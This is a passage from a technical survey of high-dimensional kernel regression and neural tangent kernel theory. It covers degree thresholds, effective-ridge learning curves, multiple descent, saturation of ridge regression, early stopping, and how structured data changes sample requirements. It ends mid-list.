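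Fitting a function with m random neurons has the same mathematical form as fitting it with a kernel on n examples. Each random neuron computes σ(⟨w_i, x⟩/√d). If w_i has fixed length and x lies on the sphere, this depends only on the angle between them. The m neurons therefore span a randomly rotated space, just as n kernel functions centred on random inputs do. Ghorbani and colleagues derive their lower bound for kernels from the one for random features by replacing the hidden weights with the training inputs.

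The linearised model that trains the hidden weights reaches one degree higher than the random-features model, because each neuron contributes d features instead of one. When m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), again with a margin at both limits, its smallest error is the energy above degree ℓ + 1. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 neurons give 1,000 random features, enough for linear functions, or 100,000 hidden weights, enough for quadratic ones. With equal numbers of parameters, the two models reach the same degree, but the hidden-weight model takes less computation to evaluate because the d features of a neuron share one pre-activation.

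The upper bounds require the activation to have nonzero Hermite coefficients at degrees up to ℓ for random features and up to ℓ + 1 for the hidden weights. The ReLU fails this condition once the range includes degree three, because its coefficients are zero at odd degrees from three upwards. (A remark in the paper gives the even degrees instead, but this contradicts the formula beside it.) Shifting the ReLU's corner by almost any amount makes these coefficients nonzero.

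Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when n and m are both finite, the smaller of the two limits the degree that can be learned. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved this for random features in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021). Their theorem assumes that n and m differ by at least a factor of d^δ and that neither is close to a whole power of d. Once m exceeds n by such a factor, the network has the same limiting error as an infinitely wide one, so adding neurons does not change that error.

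Earlier work by Rudi and Rosasco suggested that about √n random features were enough. Mei and colleagues report that this result covers targets with finite kernel norm and guarantees an error of order 1/√n. The staircase applies to targets whose norm can grow without limit as d increases, so the two results are consistent.

### The simulations

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the finite-width models on a quadratic target, which adds the squares of the first half of the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the rest, and on the cubic target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i). They used a ReLU with its corner at 0.5, fitted the weights by least squares, and measured the error on 1,500 new inputs. They averaged each result over 10 repetitions.

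Random features failed to learn the quadratic target in 20, 30, 50 and 100 dimensions. Their error stayed close to or above that of a constant prediction, and their small advantage in the lower dimensions disappeared at around 100. The hidden-weight model, tested only in 30 and 50 dimensions, learned the quadratic target, and its error appeared to approach zero as the number of examples grew. On the cubic target, it did no better than a constant prediction in either dimension.

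The theorems predict these outcomes when m is well above d and well below d². The researchers repeated the tests with ridge regression, using 240 neurons in 30 dimensions and 400 in 50 dimensions. The ridge penalty removed much of a peak in the error where the number of examples matched the number of parameters, but it did not help the models learn the targets they had failed on.

The sizes are too small to test the scaling with powers of d. With 240 neurons in 30 dimensions, there are 7,200 hidden weights and only 4,930 cubic harmonics, so the parameter count alone does not rule out learning the cubic target. The model may still fail because its features also spread over many other degrees, which leaves too few directions for the cubic harmonics.

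Neither target is hard for two-layer networks in general. When the researchers used their knowledge of the cubic target to point each neuron along a coordinate axis, and then fitted only the output weights, the error fell well below that of a constant prediction. The limitation comes from hidden weights that point in random directions and stay near their starting values.

### Related results for kernel matrices

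The case ℓ = 1 has a precursor in work on random matrices. In 2010 El Karoui studied kernel matrices with n proportional to d and showed that a nonlinear kernel is then almost linear. With the constant term included, the approximation is

K_n ≈ κ(0)J + κ′(0)G + (κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0))I,

where every entry of J is one and G has the entries t_ij. For the two-layer ReLU NTK, the coefficient of the identity is 2 − 0.318 − 1 = 0.682. This is the large-d limit of the ridge w for ℓ = 1, which is 0.677 in 100 dimensions. El Karoui's result does not need inputs on a sphere, but it concerns the eigenvalues of the matrix and not the prediction error.

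After Ghorbani and colleagues posted their preprint, Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai also studied the prediction error when n grows as a power of d, for inputs with independent coordinates. They assumed that the target has a bounded kernel norm and derived rates at which the error tends to zero. This assumption is restrictive in high dimension because ‖f‖²_K is the sum of each degree's energy divided by μ_k, so a function with norm one has energy at most μ_k at degree k. For the ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions, that is less than 0.0001 at degree two. A target with a bounded norm therefore has almost no high-degree energy, and failing to learn that part adds little error. Ghorbani and colleagues do not assume a bounded norm, so their error can level off above zero.

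### Beyond uniform inputs on the sphere

Mei and colleagues replaced the sphere by general conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. One condition is hypercontractivity: for any combination g of the leading eigenfunctions and any whole number q,

E[g(x)^(2q)] ≤ C_q (E[g(x)²])^q,

with a constant C_q that does not depend on d. It rules out eigenfunctions that are large on a few rare inputs and close to zero elsewhere, which a random sample could easily miss. Low-degree polynomials on the sphere and on the Boolean cube satisfy it. Another condition is that, once the leading eigenfunctions are removed, K(x, x) is nearly the same for most inputs. The remaining part of the kernel matrix then has a nearly constant diagonal, as a multiple of the identity requires.

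How many eigenfunctions the kernel learns depends on the gaps in its spectrum. Let λ_j be the jth largest eigenvalue and w_j the sum of all the eigenvalues after it. If

w_j/λ_j ≪ n ≪ w_j/λ_(j+1),

where ≪ means "much smaller than", kernel ridge regression learns the first j eigenfunctions and none of the rest. This compares nλ_j with the added ridge, just as in the proof for the sphere. It also handles missing degrees. For the ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions, j = 5,150 covers degrees zero to two, and the two limits are about 2,100 and 13 million. The sample must also be larger than j itself. The long plateau in the worked example lies in this range.

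Mei and colleagues also proved a version for kernel ridge regression that doesn't require a gap. The fit from n examples is close to what unlimited data would give with a larger ridge. Each coefficient then shrinks according to its eigenvalue, and there may be no sharp cutoff between learned and unlearned functions.

These results still require knowing the eigenfunctions, which is rare outside the sphere and the cube. For more general inputs, the limit on degree is less certain. If n is of order d^γ, the kernel matrix on the sphere is close to one built from polynomials of degree at most ⌊γ⌋, which is γ rounded down. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025) report in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* that Donhauser and colleagues (2021) proved only a limit of ⌊2γ⌋ for general data with bounded moments. The factor of two comes from bounding the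 matrix entry by entry. The degree-k term has about n² entries of size d^(−k/2), so this bound tends to zero only for k above 2γ.

Kaushik and colleagues lowered the limit to ⌊4γ/3⌋ for Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions, where the sum of the variances replaces d. With n of order d³, the provable limit falls from degree six to degree four, while the conjectured limit is three. They also derived a matching lower bound on the error of kernel regression for targets that depend on a few directions in input space. Their method uses general inequalities for random matrices instead of the sums over loops, and it recovers the known results for the sphere and the cube with much shorter proofs.

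The factor 4/3 comes partly from expanding the kernel in Hermite polynomials of the inner product. Provably, no such expansion can do better, even when all directions have the same variance. Gaussian inputs vary slightly in length, so the inner product of a fixed input with a random one does not have exactly the variance for which Hermite polynomials are orthogonal. When the variances are equal, separating each input's length from its direction solves this problem. The directions are uniform on a sphere, so Gegenbauer polynomials apply, and the limit returns to ⌊γ⌋. When the variances are unequal, the directions are no longer uniform, and the paper leaves open whether the limit is still ⌊γ⌋.

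## Test error near the thresholds, and the effect of noise and regularisation

The degree-ℓ theorem does not cover sample sizes comparable to N(d,k), where label noise raises test error the most. In 100 dimensions, a kernel model that exactly fits 5,000 noisy labels can have higher test error than one that exactly fits 1,000. The effective-ridge formula from the previous section predicts this increase once it includes the noise and the ridge λ.

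### The error formula with noise and a ridge

Write F_k for the target's energy at degree k and τ² for the variance of the label noise. Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula for noise-free labels, and Canatar and colleagues added noise. The effective ridge ρ now solves

n = Σ_k N(d,k) μ_k/(μ_k + ρ) + λ/ρ.

On average over training sets, the fit leaves a share v_k = ρ/(μ_k + ρ) of each degree-k coefficient unlearned. Let

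A = (1/n) Σ_k N(d,k) (1 − v_k)²,

which lies between zero and one. The test error, measured against the true function f*, is then

(Σ_k v_k² F_k + τ² A)/(1 − A).

Adding τ² gives the error on new noisy labels, (Σ_k v_k² F_k + τ²)/(1 − A). The energy that the fit misses therefore acts like label noise, and the factor 1/(1 − A) amplifies both.

As the number of examples n grows, ρ and every v_k fall, so the average fit always moves closer to the target. However, A can rise as n approaches the number of harmonics of some degree. The following values are for the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases in 100 dimensions. The target, from the earlier worked example, has energy 0.5 at degree one, 0.3 at degree two and 0.2 at degree four.

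| Examples n | No noise, λ = 0 | τ² = 1, λ = 0 | τ² = 1, λ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 5,049 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

With noisy labels and no ridge penalty, the test error rises as n approaches 5,049, the number of quadratic harmonics, and falls as n grows beyond that. A suitable ridge penalty removes the rise.

A component with eigenvalue zero has v_k = 1 at every sample size, so it acts as permanent label noise. For this network, any cubic part of the target has that effect.

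### From physics arguments to proofs

Bordelon and colleagues reached the formula in two ways, neither of them a proof. The first follows what happens when one example joins the training set. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and Φ the matrix of eigenfunction values at the training inputs. The error depends on the matrix

G = (ΦΦᵀ/λ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹.

Adding a training input with eigenfunction values φ changes G by exactly −GφφᵀG/(λ + φᵀGφ). The average of this ratio is hard to compute, but it can be approximated by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. Treating n, the number of training inputs, as a continuous variable then gives a differential equation that can be solved.

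The approximation is accurate when φᵀGφ hardly varies across inputs. On the sphere, rotation symmetry makes the average of G a multiple of the identity within each degree. If G equals its average, the addition theorem then implies that φᵀGφ is the same at every input.

The second derivation uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. It replaces a difficult average of a reciprocal with averages of whole-number powers, then extends the result to the power needed. Both derivations give the same formula.

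Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved a version of it in 2024. According to Lu, Lin and colleagues, the theorem holds at finite n and d and bounds the relative error of the approximation, which matters when the test error is close to zero. It requires concentration conditions on the eigenfunctions and restricts the part of the target that the fit misses. The version for dot-product kernels on the sphere requires a fixed fraction of the target's energy to lie above some fixed degree. The worked example meets this condition, but the smoother targets considered below do not, because their high-degree energy vanishes as d grows.

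### How well the formula fits experiments

Bordelon and colleagues compared the formula with kernel regression on the sphere, using the NTK of a four-layer ReLU network without biases. The error at each degree began to fall when n was near N(d,k), as predicted. With a larger ridge, a ten-layer NTK began to learn only at a larger n.

They also trained finite networks on targets made of harmonics of a single degree. A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons and 30-dimensional inputs followed the predicted curves. A four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer also followed them. It learned a quadratic target only after about 200 examples and did not learn a quartic one in the range tested.

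Canatar and colleagues tested the effect of noise with a linear target in 25 dimensions. Regression with the two-layer NTK matched the formula at several noise levels. A network with 50,000 hidden neurons also matched it up to a certain sample size, beyond which its finite width added error.

Canatar and colleagues also applied the formula to images. For a two-layer NTK, the eigenvalues on a set of handwritten 0s and 1s were very similar to those on 8s and 9s, but the kernel needed fewer examples to tell 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s, because more of the 0-versus-1 target's energy lay along the leading eigenfunctions. When they added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels of digits and of small colour photographs, the test error of a Gaussian kernel rose to a peak and then fell. They split the error into bias (the error of the average fit) and variance (the scatter of individual fits around that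 average), and found that variance alone caused the peak.

### The spectrum at a threshold

When n grows in proportion to N(d,k), with α = n/N(d,k) fixed, the fit learns every degree below k, and the degrees above k act as an added ridge w. The rest of the analysis concerns the matrix Y_k of degree-k harmonics at the training inputs. At a fixed α, the eigenvalues of Y_kᵀY_k/n are spread out, whereas they would all be close to 1 if there were many more examples than harmonics.

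*Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* proves that the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which random-matrix theory already gives for the covariance matrix of independent data. Its density is

α √((t₊ − t)(t − t₋))/(2πt), for t between t₋ = (1 − 1/√α)² and t₊ = (1 + 1/√α)².

If α is below one, there are fewer examples than harmonics, so a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73 with ten examples per harmonic, and between 0 and 4 with one.

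For k = 1 this is essentially the classical result. For higher degrees, the columns of Y_k are not independent. For example, x_1x_2 and x_1x_3 both depend on x_1. The proof shows that for most pairs of harmonics, the two squares are uncorrelated up to a term of order 1/d. Hypercontractivity bounds the contribution of the remaining pairs, which is negligible because there are few of them.

An eigenvalue t is the average square, over the training inputs, of one particular degree-k function. Let ξ = nμ_k/(λ + w), and write F_{>k} for the target's energy above degree k. The error is the sum of two parts:

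bias = F_k · E[1/(1 + ξt)²] + F_{>k}

variance = (τ² + F_{>k}) · (ξ²/α) · E[t/(1 + ξt)²],

where t has the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. As α increases, the first term of the bias falls from F_k to zero. The variance is close to zero when α is very small or very large, and it peaks at α = 1. At that point, some degree-k functions are almost zero on all the training inputs, and a weakly regularised fit has to give them large coefficients to reproduce the noise. The height of the peak grows as √ξ when ξ is large.

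Since N(d,k) is about d^k/k!, a learning curve can have a peak near each of the sample sizes d, d²/2, d³/6 and so on, a pattern called multiple descent. The peaks can occur without noisy labels, since the target's energy above degree k has the same effect as noise.

The theorem assumes that the target's coefficients at degree k and above are random, with mean zero and equal variance within each degree, and it averages the error over them. This restricts the result less than it may seem, because rotation symmetry makes the error averaged over training sets depend only on how much energy the target has at each degree. It remains open whether, for a fixed target, the error on a single training set stays close to that average. It did in the paper's simulations, apart from sizeable fluctuations at small n.

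Theodor Misiakiewicz also published work on ridge regression in the polynomial regime in 2022, as did Hong Hu and Yue Lu together. All three helped write the 2023 version of *Precise Learning Curves*, which combines the spectrum and the error formula for every whole-number power of d.

### When regularisation removes the peaks

Canatar and colleagues had already obtained the same error curve from their general formula. Two ratios determine the curve's shape. The effective ridge r = (λ + w)/(μ_k N(d,k)) is the total ridge divided by the weight of degree k. The effective noise q = (τ² + F_{>k})/F_k is everything that acts as noise divided by the degree-k energy being learned.

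In terms of the share v of each degree-k coefficient that the fit leaves unlearned, their result simplifies to

α = (v + r)(1 − v)/v

error = F_{>k} + F_k · (v²(v + r) + q v(1 − v))/(v² + r).

The table shows the factor that multiplies F_k when q = 1:

| n/N(d,k) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.42 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4.57 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

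A value above one means the fit does worse than ignoring degree k. With r = 0.01, this happens even with half as many examples as harmonics.

Canatar and colleagues proved from this formula that r = q gives the smallest error at every α. The factor then reduces to v itself, which always decreases as n grows, so an optimal ridge leaves no peak. In terms of λ, the optimum is

λ = μ_k N(d,k) (τ² + F_{>k})/F_k − w.

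For the quadratic stage of the worked example, this gives 0.477 × 1.2/0.3 − 0.200, or about 1.7, the value used in the first table. When the right-hand side is negative, the high degrees of the kernel already regularise the fit too strongly, and λ = 0 is the best non-negative choice.

A smaller ridge produces a peak only if the effective noise is large enough. For r ≥ 1 the condition is q > 2r + 1, and for smaller r the threshold has a more complicated formula. Without an explicit ridge, the two-layer ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions has these values:

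| Degree k | Effective ridge r | Effective noise q needed for a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

In the worked example, q at degree two is 0.67 without label noise and 4 with τ² = 1, so only the noisy curve rises near 5,049 examples.

Depth strengthens this built-in regularisation, as Canatar and colleagues observed. Calculated from the shares of the trace given earlier, r at degree one rises from 0.68 with two layers of weights to about 4.0 with six. Deeper kernels are therefore less prone to peaks, but they also learn more slowly. The two-layer kernel needs about 7d examples to recover 90% of each linear coefficient, and the six-layer kernel needs about 37d.

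Simulations in *Precise Learning Curves* show the same dependence on the kernel. The kernels had degree weights that shrank by a constant factor from one degree to the next, and the simulations used noise-free labels and λ = 0. For one-layer convolutional kernels, the curves had pronounced peaks at factors of 32 and 128 but only fell at factors of 2 and 8. For a dot-product kernel with a factor of 32 in 24 dimensions, the predicted curve followed the simulated peaks closely up to 24,000 examples, even though the theorem applies to the limit of large d.

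### How fast the error falls for smoother targets

So far, the target has had a fixed amount of energy at each degree, and the test error levels off above zero. If the high-degree energy instead shrinks as d grows, the error tends to zero, and we can ask how fast it does so.

The standard way to describe such targets is a source condition with exponent s ≥ 0:

Σ_k F_k/μ_k^s ≤ R,

where R does not depend on d. (From here on, s is this exponent and T is training time.) Since μ_k is of order d^(−k), the condition limits the energy at degree k to order d^(−sk). For s = 0 it requires only a bounded mean square, and for s = 1 it bounds the kernel norm ‖f*‖_K. Larger values of s describe smoother targets.

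Let n be of order d^γ, and suppose that the labels have noise of fixed variance. Estimating all the coefficients up to degree p costs about N(d,p)/n, which is of order d^(p−γ). Leaving out the higher degrees costs at most order d^(−s(p+1)). Including degree p is worthwhile as long as its energy, d^(−sp), exceeds the cost of estimating it, which holds for p below γ/(s + 1). With p equal to γ/(s + 1) rounded down, the error is of order

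d^(−min{γ − p, s(p + 1)}).

This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a faster rate on the hardest target that satisfies the source condition. Lu, Zhang and colleagues proved this for s = 1 in *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023). Their upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor when γ is an even number. For other values of γ, the bounds agree except for a logarithmic factor in one and an arbitrarily small power in the other.

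The rate has plateaus. For s = 1, the error stays of order 1/d from d to d² examples, then falls to order 1/d² at d³ examples and stays there until d⁴. In 100 dimensions, going from 100 to 10,000 examples would therefore improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. In this range, the data are good enough to determine the constant part of the target, but estimating the linear part would add more error than it removes.

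Lu, Zhang and colleagues also use the name "multiple descent" for a different effect. When they write the error as a power of n instead of d, the exponent goes up and down, from −1/2 at γ = 2 to −2/3 at γ = 3 and back to −1/2 at γ = 4. The error itself does not rise, unlike at the peaks described above.

*Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (2024) extends these results to ridge regression for every s > 0, and *On the Pinsker bound of inner product kernel regression in large dimensions* (2024) describes the minimax error more precisely than by its order alone. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) also finds the plateaus in product kernels, so they are not specific to the sphere.

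### Early stopping and the saturation of ridge regression

Lu, Zhang and colleagues reached the optimal rate by stopping gradient descent early. After time T, gradient descent leaves a share exp(−μ_kT) of each degree-k component unlearned, so stopping between times d^p and d^(p+1) limits the fit to degree p or less, much as a ridge penalty would.

Their rule sets the stopping time T from the eigenvalues of K_n/n and the noise level, which makes T of order √n. For s = 1 this is the right choice at every γ. Since √n is of order d^(γ/2), training stops after fitting the degrees below γ/2, which are the ones worth estimating.

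Ridge regression with λ = n/T leaves a share of about 1/(1 + μ_kT) of a component unlearned. Ridge regression and gradient descent learn nearly the same share when μ_kT is small, but the shares they leave unlearned differ greatly when μ_kT is large. At μ_kT = 100, ridge regression leaves about 1% of the component unlearned, while gradient descent leaves a share of e^(−100).

This difference matters for smooth targets. When s = 2 and n is of order d², the best error is of order d^(−2). Gradient descent attains it, up to logarithmic factors, by stopping soon after it has fitted the constant function. Ridge regression leaves an error of about 1/T² in the constant function. A larger T reduces that error, but the fit then starts to reproduce noise through the linear harmonics, which adds an error of about d(μ_1T)²/n, or T²/d³. The two errors balance when T is of order d^(3/4), and the total error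 is then of order d^(−1.5). In 100 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is ten times the best possible error.

Statisticians call this limitation saturation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, proved that gradient descent in continuous time with the best stopping time attains the minimax rate for every s > 0 and γ > 0, up to logarithmic factors. For s ≥ 1, ridge regression with the best λ has error of order

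d^(−min{γ − p, (γ − p + ps̃ + 1)/2, s̃(p + 1)}), where s̃ = min{s, 2},

again up to logarithmic factors. It is slower than gradient descent when

- 1 < s ≤ 2 and γ lies between p(s + 1) + 1 and p(s + 1) + 2s − 1, or
- s > 2 and γ lies between p(s + 1) + 1 and (p + 1)(s + 1).

In a fixed dimension, saturation affects ridge regression only when s > 2. When n grows as a power of d, saturation begins at s > 1. Repeating ridge regression on the residual errors for q rounds raises this threshold from 1 to q.

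Saturation also shortens the plateaus. Under the minimax rate, each plateau has length 1 in γ. For ridge regression with s between 1 and 2, the length is 2 − s, so the plateaus vanish at s = 2.

### Using each example once

Practical training usually computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples rather than the full dataset. In *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest case, in which each step uses one example and each example is used only once. They compared two ways of controlling the noise in the steps.

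The first method trains in about log₂ n stages of about n/log₂ n steps each, keeping the step size constant within a stage and reducing it between stages. For s ≥ 1, it attains the minimax rate at every γ, up to an extra factor of at most log²d. With the initial step size used in the theorem, the first stage amounts to a training time of about d^p, times a logarithmic factor, which is long enough to fit degree p but too short to fit degree p + 1.

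The second method uses a constant step size η and averages the functions from all n steps. It attains the minimax rate for s between zero and one, but for s > 1 it saturates at some values of γ. The average includes the early functions, so about 1/(nημ) of the initial error remains in a component with eigenvalue μ, as under ridge regression. The method with shrinking steps outputs only the last function, and its error in large-eigenvalue components falls exponentially.

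### When training can continue to interpolation

Early stopping requires choosing a stopping time, so the effect of training for too long matters. Lu, Lin and colleagues worked out the order of the error at every stage of the path. They let T be of order d^u, or equivalently λ/n of order d^(−u), with u fixed as d grew. Exact interpolation corresponds to u = ∞.

Label noise adds two terms to the test error of an interpolating fit. Let ℓ be γ rounded down. The first term comes from estimating the coefficients up to degree ℓ and is about N(d,ℓ)/n, which is of order d^(ℓ−γ). The second comes from the narrow spikes that make the fit pass through each noisy label, because they slightly affect predictions elsewhere. It is about n/N(d,ℓ+1), which is of order d^(γ−ℓ−1). Both terms are of order d^(−1/2) when γ is halfway between two whole numbers, and at any other γ one of them is larger, so the error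 of an interpolating fit to noisy labels cannot be of smaller order than d^(−1/2).

Near-interpolation adds error that disappears in the limit for targets whose error levels off at a positive value, so it looked harmless in the degree-ℓ theorem. For a smooth target, this added error can be the largest part of the total.

The optimal rate survives all the way to interpolation if the minimax error is itself no smaller than these costs. Lu, Lin and colleagues show that this holds for 0 < s ≤ Γ(γ), where the threshold is

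| Range of γ | Γ(γ) |
|---|---|
| 0 < γ ≤ 1/2 | no limit on s |
| ℓ < γ ≤ ℓ + 1/2, with ℓ ≥ 1 | (γ − ℓ)/ℓ |
| ℓ + 1/2 < γ < ℓ + 1 | (ℓ + 1 − γ)/(ℓ + 1) |
| γ a whole number | 0 |

The threshold is 0.5 at γ = 1.5 and 0.25 at γ = 2.5. It never exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 1/2, so stopping early is better throughout that range for targets that satisfy the source condition with s = 1.

When s is above the threshold, the error just before interpolation exceeds the minimax error by a factor that grows as a power of d. For example, with s = 1, γ = 1.5 and d = 100, there are 1,000 examples. Under gradient descent, the error is of order 1/d until T reaches d^0.75, or about 30. It then grows to order d^(−1/2) by the time T reaches d, or 100, and stays there through interpolation. Ignoring constants, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The increase comes from fitting the linear harmonics, because estimating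 their coefficients adds more error than leaving them out would.

With s = 0.4 and the same γ, the linear part has enough energy to be worth estimating. The minimax error is then of order d^(−1/2), and training beyond the optimal time still gives an error of that order.

These results require the target to have close to the maximum energy that the source condition allows at the relevant degrees. A target with less energy there can have a smaller error. Lu, Lin and colleagues also tested the predicted exponents with a Gaussian kernel and label noise of variance one. With γ = 1.5 and 3,000 to 5,000 examples, the measured exponents matched the theory well for both ridge regression and gradient descent. However, the dimension d varied only from about 208 to 292, which is a narrow range for estimating a power of d.

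They proved the same orders for ridge regression on other input spaces, including the Boolean cube, provided γ is not a whole number and the eigenvalues have the same block structure.

### What is known for ReLU networks

The proofs of these rates require κ to be infinitely differentiable on [−1, 1]. The ReLU NTK has a square-root singularity at t = 1 at every depth, so the theorems do not apply to it. The proofs also require the low-degree power-series coefficients to be positive, but the bias-free two-layer ReLU NTK has zero coefficients at degrees three and five.

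Papers differ on how much the missing degrees matter. Lu, Li and colleagues write that the results extend easily to kernels with some zero coefficients, such as the two-layer NTK. The current version of the 2023 paper by Lu, Zhang and colleagues states that its results do not cover zero coefficients.

The Marchenko–Pastur theorem and the error formula at the thresholds require the degree weights to have a finite sum and to be nonzero at low degrees, but they do not require smoothness. A bias or a third layer of weights makes a ReLU network's degree weights nonzero at low degrees. However, the theorem assumes that the degree weights do not depend on d, which is only approximately true for a real network.

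For early stopping, Lu, Zhang and colleagues also prove a general bound that requires only a bounded kernel. It implies that the ReLU NTK's error is of order at most n^(−1/2) on targets with kernel norm at most one. For smooth kernels, n^(−1/2) is the optimal rate when γ is an even whole number, but the optimal rate is faster at other values of γ. These theorems do not establish whether the ReLU NTK also attains those faster rates. It seems plausible for deeper networks, since their low-degree eigenvalues are also of order d^(−k).

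For stochastic gradient descent in a fixed dimension d, Zhang and colleagues proved that with decreasing step sizes and the ReLU NTK of any fixed depth, the error falls as n^(−sd/(sd+d−1)) for s ≥ 1, up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate for fixed d. In 100 dimensions with s = 1, the rate is about n^(−0.503), which is close to the general bound, and the constants may depend strongly on d.

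They also ran simulations with an NTK for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, and the measured decay agreed with the rates proved for smooth kernels. The number of examples only doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000, so this is limited evidence that those rates also hold for the NTK.

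## When the limit on degree stops applying: structured data, convolution and learned features

Learning a degree-k function requires on the order of d^k examples when the inputs vary equally in all directions, the kernel treats all directions alike, and the kernel stays fixed during training. When any of these conditions fails, some degree-k functions require far fewer examples.

### Inputs that vary mostly in a few directions

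The NTK classifies about 90% of Fashion-MNIST test images correctly, even though the training set would be too small for it to learn a general quadratic function if the images were uniform on a sphere. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, based on a model in which the inputs vary most in the directions the target depends on.

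In this model, d_0 signal coordinates have variance r² and the remaining d − d_0 noise coordinates have variance one. Each group is uniform on its own sphere, the target depends only on the signal coordinates, and both d_0 and r² grow as fixed powers of d. Kernel ridge regression then follows the degree-ℓ theorem with d replaced by an effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²).

Learning degree ℓ then takes about d_eff^ℓ examples. The theorem requires a smooth κ whose derivatives at zero are positive up to order ℓ, and a ridge λ that stays bounded as d grows.

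The formula follows from the eigenvalues. Each signal coordinate is r times a variable z_i of variance one, so the signal part of the kernel's argument ⟨x, x′⟩/d is (r²/d) Σ_i z_i z′_i. Every signal coordinate therefore contributes a factor r²/d, where uniform inputs would give 1/d. A degree-k function of the signal coordinates has an eigenvalue of order (r²/d)^k, and learning it takes about (d/r²)^k examples. Increasing r stops helping once d/r² falls to d_0, because learning from the signal coordinates alone is still a d_0-dimensional problem.

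The researchers tested this with d = 1,024, d_0 = 16 and values of r² from 1 to about 500. Ignoring constant factors, the theory gives these sample sizes:

| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

The target was a degree-four polynomial with no linear part. When Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the NTK's test error against log n/log d_eff, the curves for different r² nearly coincided, and the error fell to that of the best degree-ℓ polynomial at about n = d_eff^ℓ. A trained network with 4,096 hidden neurons had a much lower error than the kernel. The network's error also grew as r² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and they give no explanation for this growth.

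The effective dimension also changes how the two linearised finite-width models compare. With m neurons, the hidden-weight model has md parameters, but only about m·d_eff of them help fit the target. Random features therefore did better than hidden weights in the experiments at the same number of parameters, whereas on uniform inputs the two models reach the same degree.

For images, low spatial frequencies act as the signal coordinates, since they contain most of the variation and most of the information about the label. On the original Fashion-MNIST images, the trained network, its linearised versions and even a quadratic polynomial had similar accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies of all training and test images, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. The kernels and linearised models lost accuracy rapidly, and the trained network lost much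 less.

They also did the reverse, replacing the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs kept their dominant directions, but these no longer carried information about the labels. Again the kernels deteriorated much faster than the networks, for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. A kernel therefore needs the target to depend on the inputs' dominant directions.

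### Predicting learning curves from the data covariance

Real data have a whole range of variances instead of two. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, propose a formula for the eigenvalues in that case. Let γ_1, γ_2, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, and let z_i be the coordinate along direction i, rescaled to variance one. On the sphere whose radius is the typical length of the data, expand the kernel as

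K(x, x′) = Σ_k (c_k/k!) ⟨x, x′⟩^k.

The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, h_(α_1)(z_1) h_(α_2)(z_2)…, with eigenvalues

c_k γ_1^(α_1) γ_2^(α_2)…, where k = α_1 + α_2 + …

When every direction has variance one, c_k is κ^(k)(0)/d^k, and the formula reduces to the limit law for μ_k. When the variances are unequal, degree alone no longer determines the order of learning. For a Gaussian kernel of width h, c_k is proportional to h^(−2k). If one direction has variance 0.1h² and another has variance 0.001h², the quadratic Hermite polynomial in the stronger direction has eigenvalue 0.01 relative to the constant function, and the linear function in the weaker direction has eigenvalue 0.001, so the kernel learns the quadratic function first.

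The researchers proposed the formula as an ansatz, proved it for Gaussian data in two limits, and tested it by experiment in other cases. One limit is a Gaussian kernel whose width goes to infinity, and the other is a dot-product kernel whose c_k shrink ever faster with k. In both limits, each power of ⟨x, x′⟩ contributes far more than the next. The eigenfunctions then come from taking the powers of the coordinates in order of degree and making each one orthogonal to those before it, which gives Hermite polynomials for Gaussian data.

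On image datasets, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those of large kernel matrices. The tests covered a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10), a Laplace kernel on photographs of house numbers, and a ReLU NTK on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

Karkada and colleagues then put the eigenvalues into the effective-ridge formula to predict test error. The formula also requires the target's coefficient along each Hermite polynomial. They estimated up to 30,000 coefficients from 80,000 labelled samples, after removing the overlaps between polynomials that arise because images are not exactly Gaussian. The predictions matched measured learning curves for single Hermite polynomials and for real classification tasks such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd digits. Predictions based on a Gaussian with equal variance in all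 directions were badly wrong.

The ansatz fails under three conditions:

- The kernel is too narrow, so that high powers of ⟨x, x′⟩ are no longer small compared with low ones.
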